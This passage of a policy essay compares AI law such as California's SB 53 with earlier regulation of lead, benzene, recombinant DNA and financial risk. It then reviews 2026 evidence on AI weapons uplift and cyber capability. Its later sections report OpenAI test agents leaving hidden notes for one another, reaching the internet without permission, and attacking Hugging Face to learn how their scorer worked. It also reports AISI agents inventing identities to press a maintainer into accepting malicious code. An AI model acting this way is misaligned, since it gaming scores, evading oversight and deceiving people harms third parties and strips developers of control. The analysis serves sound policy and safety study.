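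The NIH also revised its guidelines quickly. Researchers found that the weakened laboratory strain did poorly in the human gut, and that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The agency relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special precautions.

The caution slowed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a military laboratory in England to get the required level of containment. But human insulin made with the new technique was on sale by the early 1980s, so the guidelines did no lasting damage to the field.

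AI developers may find it harder to get rules relaxed in the same way. Biologists could keep using the strain they had tested, so their safety results still applied. After an AI developer shows that one model is safe, it trains a more capable one, and the earlier result may not apply to the new model.

### Leaded gasoline

The law was slow to restrict leaded gasoline. Oil companies began adding lead in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. After several workers died of lead poisoning, the Surgeon General appointed a committee to consider the danger to the public. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might take years to appear and asked for more research. The government did little of that research, and the industry paid for most of the studies over the next few decades.

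In 1970 Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), even the manufacturers of lead additives did not seriously dispute that high levels of lead were toxic, that the body could absorb it from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. They disputed how much the exhaust mattered, since people also got lead from food and some small children ate old paint, and nobody can tell which source the lead in a person's blood came from.

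The EPA decided it was virtually impossible to identify the exact level at which airborne lead becomes dangerous. But in November 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Refiners could follow that rule without knowing what the law meant by "endanger."

The manufacturers sued, and a panel of three judges first ruled for them. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required the agency to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

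In 1976 the full court voted five to four to reverse that decision. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses, so the agency could act before anyone had proved actual harm. He also rejected the companies' fallback argument that the harm had to be probable. He reasoned that danger depends on both likelihood and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" could justify regulation.

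Wright relied partly on a case from the year before, about a mining company that was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. No one had proven that swallowing the waste caused cancer, but another appeals court ordered the company to stop anyway. The court gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was uncertain.

This reasoning should appeal to defenders of AI laws, since the harms they fear are much greater than lead poisoning. But the EPA had found a "significant" risk from a substance that everyone knew was poisonous. The decision would help a regulator with evidence of a small chance of a large harm much more than one with only a theory of how the harm could happen.

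Better measurements came after the EPA limited lead in gasoline. From 1976 to 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. This was strong evidence that exhaust had been a major source of that lead, and researchers could collect it only because the EPA had acted. The agency sharply tightened the limit in 1985, as Judge Silberman recounted in a later case, after calculating that the benefits would be several times the costs.

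Waiting until the 1970s to regulate leaded gasoline exposed two generations of children to lead from exhaust. Researchers now believe lead harms children's intelligence at levels far below those that cause obvious symptoms. In the 1980s and 1990s, refiners' favorite replacement for lead was a chemical called MTBE, which by the end of the 1990s had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. The Clean Air Act had anticipated this kind of problem by requiring the EPA to find, before banning an additive, that the likely replacement wouldn't be equally dangerous. Thomas McGarity's *MTBE* identifies five decisions at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the pollution, so he doesn't treat it as an argument for keeping lead.

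### Benzene

Four years after the lead decision, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule on benzene, a chemical found in gasoline and solvents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) knew that heavy exposure caused leukemia, but the best studies were of workers who had breathed far more than the legal limit of ten parts per million. OSHA's policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as the industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit to one part per million without finding that exposure at the old limit was dangerous.

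The Court struck the rule down five to four, without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find a "significant" risk before it could regulate. He gave two examples in a passage that only two other justices joined. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer clearly wouldn't be significant. But if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapors containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it.

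The risks in Stevens's examples differ by a factor of a million, and he let OSHA choose a level between them. He said his requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA didn't have to wait for deaths or calculate an exact probability, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

OSHA might have met this test using its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about one in 2,000, half the one-in-1,000 risk in Stevens's second example. But OSHA rejected the estimate and relied on its policy, and the justices expressed no opinion on what the evidence could have supported.

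The EPA won the lead case and OSHA lost the benzene case, but neither court required proof that anyone had already been harmed. OSHA lost because it thought it didn't need to find a significant risk, which the EPA had done.

OSHA eventually did the calculations and adopted the same limit again in 1987. Two occupational health researchers, William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, later estimated that workers' exposures during the delay would cause between 30 and 490 extra leukemia deaths. OSHA could have prevented some of these deaths by attempting the calculations in 1978.

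An AI regulator held to the same test would have little trouble with the size of the risk, since even the median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction is almost four times the level in Stevens's second example. The harder part would be defending that number in court, because it rests only on the forecasters' judgment, whereas OSHA had records of workers who had died. But the decision interprets one statute and limits one agency, so it doesn't determine how much a legislature has to know before it passes a law.

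Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed its own job to OSHA. The statute told the agency to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", which he thought gave it no idea of how safe a workplace had to be when it couldn't identify a safe level of exposure. No other justice joined him, but a company could make the same argument against a federal law that let the Commerce Department block AI models with "unacceptable" risks and gave no further guidance.

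The case left more room for duties to gather information. Stevens wrote that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even for workers exposed to less than the limit, to check whether the limit was right. OSHA later applied this idea to cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department court filing, the Secretary of Labor had found too little evidence of a significant risk from the dust there. Medical experts unanimously recommended health checks anyway, partly to find out how large the risk was. OSHA required the checks, and a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in 1987. This is probably the best precedent for SB 53, because OSHA imposed a duty to look for harm where it could not show a significant risk.

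### Systemic financial risk

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress had plenty of losses to learn from. The government had committed more than $180 billion to rescue the insurer AIG, whose collapse might have caused other firms to fail. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that could place a firm other than a bank under stricter supervision if "material financial distress" at the firm could "pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States".

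The act gave no number for either phrase, so the council published guidance that defined them. In 2014 it designated the insurer MetLife, which sued. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the designation. She found that the council had ignored or abandoned two of its own definitions, reversing its position on whether it would consider how vulnerable MetLife was to distress and on what it meant to threaten financial stability. The council "insists that it changed nothing. But clearly it did so", she wrote, according to American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*.

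She also objected that the council had deliberately left out the cost to MetLife, as FindKnowDo's *D.C. District Court Calls FSOC's Review of MetLife's Status "Fatally Flawed"* reports. According to Courthouse News, Treasury Secretary Jack Lew disagreed "strongly" and promised to appeal. The next administration dropped the appeal, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three firms it had designated.

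MetLife won because the council had defined the statute's words and then hadn't followed its own definitions. The judge didn't strike down the words themselves, so the ruling wasn't about constitutional vagueness. This should reassure developers. If the Commerce Department published criteria for an "imminent catastrophic risk" and then suspended a model that didn't meet them, the developer could make MetLife's argument. The department would also need a good explanation if it had considered only how bad a disaster would be and not how likely the model was to cause one.

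The ruling also poses a problem for people who want a strong regulator, because an agency that publishes detailed definitions gives companies more ways to challenge it. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to publish vague ones. Congress could prevent this by requiring the agency to publish specific criteria before it uses its power, and by letting it revise them if it gives reasons.

### The cost of early caution

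Skeptics draw a different lesson from this history. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) argues that precautionary rules stop people from learning by trial and error. He says that in the United States "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. He means that engineers normally make a technology cheaper and better by building it many times, and regulation prevented this.

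Thierer takes the phrase from a book by J. Storrs Hall and doesn't measure the effect. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. Regulation was probably an important cause, but interest rates were also rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected.

Safety rules may still have caused many deaths if they led utilities to burn coal instead of using nuclear power. In 1980 the NRC's own advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours it generated, slightly more than a large reactor produces in a year. For the same amount of nuclear power, the committee proposed a maximum of ten delayed deaths from cancer and a goal of fewer than two. At the estimated rate, a coal plant that generated that much electricity every year for 30 years would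 kill between 300 and 6,000 people without an accident. The 1957 study's figure for a very bad reactor accident was 3,400 deaths, so burning coal instead could have killed about as many people.

This is a serious warning for anyone who proposes licensing AI, especially if advanced models turn out to be useful in medicine. It applies much less to a disclosure law such as SB 53, which doesn't let a regulator keep a model off the market. Even Thierer accepts that precautionary rules may be necessary for particular, seriously risky uses of AI, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition.

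He also complains that people who warn of "AI risk" or "existential risk" often fail to define the terms precisely enough to regulate by. The history of nuclear regulation partly supports this complaint. Because "adequate protection" had no fixed meaning, the regulator could keep adding requirements without having to show that plants had been unsafe. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners noted that a sample of plants was safer than the health goals required, and that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". A clear definition of "safe enough" would have made it harder for the agency to leave open whether its rules were too strict.

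### Comparing AI with the earlier cases

The table compares what each law or set of rules had to work with.

| Case | Route to harm | Past losses | Who interpreted the rules | How they changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1954 | Understood | None from commercial reactors | Atomic Energy Commission, later the NRC | Numerical goals after 32 years |
| Leaded gasoline, 1973 | A known poison, but the share from exhaust was disputed | Lead poisoning, mostly from other sources | EPA | A much lower limit in 1985 |
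| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Hypothetical | None | NIH | Relaxed within three years |
| Benzene, 1978 | Understood at high doses | Deaths from leukemia | OSHA | Struck down in 1980, readopted in 1987 |
| Systemic risk, 2010 | Seen in 2008 | Enormous | Financial Stability Oversight Council | The council's guidance |
| Frontier AI, SB 53, 2025 | Fairly clear for weapons and cyberattacks, disputed for loss of control | None close to the law's threshold | Developers, the attorney general and courts | Amendment by the legislature |

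The risk that AI will help someone make a weapon resembles the risk from leaded gasoline. Scientists know how a toxin or a virus kills people, and the dispute is over how much a model adds to what an attacker could learn elsewhere. The EPA had similar difficulty determining how much of the lead in people's blood came from exhaust, and it based its regulation on whether exhaust contributed significantly to the total. A regulator could apply the same standard to the help a model gives an attacker, and unlike the EPA, it can measure that contribution directly with an experiment like the imagined toxin test.

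When California passed SB 53, loss of control looked more like recombinant DNA, in that the danger was still hypothetical, but the incidents of 2026 have since made parts of the route to it less so. Extinction caused by a superintelligence has no good match in the table. The biologists at Asilomar feared infection, a familiar cause of death, and they had the suspect bacteria in their laboratories. Druzin and colleagues quote a legislative analysis of SB 1047 that describes the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The 1954 act also covered reactors that nobody in the country had built commercially, but engineers had already run experimental ones and knew the physics.

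AI law differs most from the earlier cases in lacking an expert agency that can make binding rules. In every earlier case, an agency turned a general aim into specific requirements, such as a limit of half a gram of lead per gallon of gasoline, and could change them without a new statute. SB 53 leaves much of that work to the developers. CAISI has expertise in testing models but no power to make binding rules for them. An open phrase such as "catastrophic risk" would be easier to defend in a law that created the regulator proposed in the federal drafts than it is in a state law that relies on the attorney general for enforcement.

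The NIH could relax its guidelines so soon because it funded research on the danger and could act on the results itself. California's Department of Technology can't relax SB 53 on its own, and in its yearly review it doesn't have to consider whether the safety duties have become stricter than the evidence justifies. Legislators who take the skeptics' reading of nuclear power seriously could add that question to the review and require the department to say in advance which test results would justify dropping a duty.

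## What tests and incidents have made specific

The NIH could relax its rules on genetic engineering quickly because biologists had tested for the danger they had imagined. AI researchers have begun to do the same for SB 53's three routes to catastrophe: weapons, unsupervised crimes such as cyberattacks, and escape from control. Several accidents in the summer of 2026 added further evidence.

### From hazard to harm

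Some people who study catastrophic AI risk share the critics' complaint. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote that people mostly discuss extinction in vague terms and rarely trace how today's systems could develop into a threat to humanity. Chin proposed a method that borrows from safety engineering. The analyst names a hazard (something that could cause harm), an event that releases it, and the consequence, then fills in the steps between them.

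For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI system with advanced biological abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. To get from the hazard to the consequence, a malicious person has to get access to the system, design the pathogen, produce it and release it. A diagram of these steps shows where safeguards could go. A developer can restrict the system, for example, and a health agency can prepare for an outbreak. It also shows what researchers need to measure, because the attacker might fail at any step.

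Chin found real precedents for biological attacks and cyberattacks. Anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others in the United States in 2001, and the Stuxnet computer worm reportedly disabled 1,000 Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Chin calls the anthrax letters one of the worst biological attacks in history, but their 22 victims are fewer than half the number SB 53 requires for a catastrophe.

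Loss of control was harder to map. Chin found that people who expect a sudden AI takeover usually argue that a superintelligence would seek power whatever its goals were, without describing the physical steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Chin had to base a diagram on a fictional scenario in which an AI makes bioweapons and builds drones. The closest precedent was a coup by human soldiers in Chile in 1973. So in September 2025 the critics were largely right that this route to catastrophe was vague.

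A detailed route isn't necessarily a likely one. Chin assigned no probabilities and didn't estimate the size of any harm, and each diagram shows one scenario among many. Anyone could draw a similar diagram for an alien invasion, so the method helps only if someone then tests the steps.

### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, the dispute is over how much a model helps someone who lacks training. Until recently most of the evidence came from written tests, on which the best models outperform human experts. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgment that are hard to learn from text.

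*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. The researchers paid 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. A random group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous answers.

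Four people in the first group and five in the second completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person is not meaningful, but the result is evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists.

The trial's result is only weak evidence against a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but only about 6% of all participants did. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

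Hong and colleagues tried to get around this by combining the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that the models helped at all. People with access to the models also tended to get further before they failed, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

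Skeptics can use this trial to support Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to restrict materials and equipment instead of models. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and 144 of the 153 still failed. A terrorist would have to obtain both and then join the steps into a single project, which the trial didn't require.

Defenders can answer that the models are out of date. The participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do. A determined attacker might also have more training, more time or more skill at getting answers out of a model than an undergraduate working half-days for eight weeks.

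Developers have not waited for trials of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025 because its models were approaching the "high" capability threshold for biology in its safety framework. The trial began the same month, and its results came out the following February. The results don't contradict OpenAI's assessment, since the threshold concerns what a model can do and the trial measured what novices managed to do with it. But with a delay this long, a developer can seldom have the better evidence a trial provides before it has to choose its safeguards.

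The trial gives legislators an estimate for one step in making a biological weapon, with a wide margin of error. It didn't measure how many people want to make such a weapon, and it can't be used to estimate how many people an attack would kill, because the participants made a virus that isn't known to cause disease. If models multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.4, they also multiply the danger by 1.4, but nobody knows how large the danger is without them.

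### Cyberattacks

Researchers can test a model's hacking skills more directly, because they can let it attack a copy of a computer network without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network for this purpose. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

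A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which captured the network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial systems, that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the first network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling. The estimate was every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months by February 2026, and the two newest models then beat that trend by a wide margin.

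The simulated networks were easy targets in some ways. They had no security staff watching for intruders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn took this to mean that the question of the threat Anthropic had described was still unsettled.

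OpenAI made a stronger claim about a later model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. On September 1, after more tests, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI believed Astra had reached it. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation.

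Irregular, a security company that tested Astra together with OpenAI, gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in an up-to-date mobile device. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

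This is hard to reconcile with a threshold that mentions "hardened" systems, unless a system can be hardened without being fully hardened. OpenAI had other evidence too, so the designation may well be right. But the company's definition depends on an adjective, as the statutes do, and two sets of experts could read the same results differently. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so even a "Critical" model could be released to the public with more safeguards.

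One company's safeguards on its model protect people only until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the most advanced models in hacking skills by less than in 2025, when it had measured a gap of six to ten months. It didn't know whether downloadable models would also match the latest jump in ability.

How a frontier model can carry out a successful break-in is now fairly well documented, but how a break-in would lead to a catastrophe is not. A break-in harms 50 people only if it disables something they depend on, such as a hospital's equipment, and nobody can repair it in time. The simulations end when the attacker controls the network, so they can't measure whether this would happen.

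### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and has security staff, though no human had told them to.

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of them found they could leave notes for one another in software they all used, and reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the software broke down in early July, the people who repaired it didn't know that agents had been leaving notes there. They accidentally erased the notes and allowed testing to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period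 as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The tests that followed asked agents to break into software and retrieve hidden data. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks set up a new message board on July 8. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that started on July 11.

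METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without doing the task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had never included such a check, so the information they broke in to get couldn't have raised their scores.

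Many agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had to rebuild parts of its systems, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It didn't yet know who was responsible.

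OpenAI didn't know either. Its own alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the attack began, and the company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. By then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected and that its response involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research". In these accounts, neither company gives a dollar figure or mentions anyone being hurt.

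Most of this story comes from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from it. METR's investigation is a valuable but limited check. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It had to rely on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read most of the transcripts. It also admits that, while writing the report, it kept in mind that a company might not invite outsiders in again. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

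### What the breach does to the argument

Skeptics see the breach as a serious security failure that a careful company could have prevented with tools it already had. The test required the agents to hack, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it gives its customers, and the agents were trying to get a high score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test, and that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

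Defenders can accept nearly all of that. OpenAI had the tools and didn't use them on these tests, and a legal duty exists partly to make companies use the precautions they have. The company called the breach a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called it a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

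The breach also bears on whether anyone can specify a danger in advance. Chin's diagram of sudden loss of control, drawn ten months earlier, assumed a single superintelligent AI. The breach involved hundreds of agents, none of them superintelligent, that got in one another's way and argued about tactics. A law requiring safeguards against the route in the diagram would not have covered it. A duty to monitor agents during tests, or to report unexplained access to the internet, might have exposed it in May even if nobody had foreseen the message board. This supports the defenders' case for broad duties to look for problems, though critics can fairly reply that a legislator who asked for a threat model in 2025 would have received the wrong one.

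The breach was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days before OpenAI noticed. But OpenAI could then stop the tests. Its account doesn't describe the agents trying to resist shutdown, and many of their runs had already ended on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine. The takeover that Chin had to illustrate with fiction would require an AI that people can't stop even after they discover what it is doing.

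### A second case at AISI

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI had a smaller accident of its own, so the problem may not be limited to one company's mistakes. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

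In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so none of them had to escape. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to complete by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI doesn't know whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

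These numbers seem to be a first estimate of how likely a model is to take unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to others. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behavior is under other conditions. Even so, a developer that ran Mythos 5 under these conditions again would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen unsanctioned action.

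### How far this is from a catastrophe

These incidents fall far short of the thresholds in the laws. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the breach or from AISI's accident, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The biology trial found a modest effect at most, and the network simulations had no defenders. Skeptics are still right that no AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes.

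But she can no longer say that nobody has explained how an AI system could get out of its developer's control. In 2023 the explanations rested mostly on thought experiments, but now there are dated incidents, transcripts and a victim to cite. The Hugging Face breach also makes the cyber route clearer by filling part of the gap that AISI's simulations left. The agents got into a working company that had people and software looking for intruders, and they kept going for days. But Hugging Face detected them, and its public products seem to have survived intact, so the breach is also evidence that defenders can limit the damage, which is the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

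Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from small ones, but AI researchers have no equivalent method for AI incidents. They have only a handful of incidents and don't know how much rarer the large ones are. For every thousand break-ins in which a company loses a few weeks' work, there might be one that kills 50 people. The ratio might instead be one in a million, or there might be no deadly break-ins because they face different obstacles. People who find the incidents frightening usually argue that models are improving quickly and that the next swarm will be more capable. That is reasonable, given AISI's doubling times, but better models also help the people who repair software, and nobody has measured which effect will be larger.

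Researchers could narrow some of these gaps fairly soon. Someone could repeat the biology trial with current models and more participants, and AISI is already building simulated networks with active defenses. It will take longer to learn how quickly AI accidents become rarer as they get larger, because that requires counting the small ones. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and told the public, but OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, and nobody outside the company knew.
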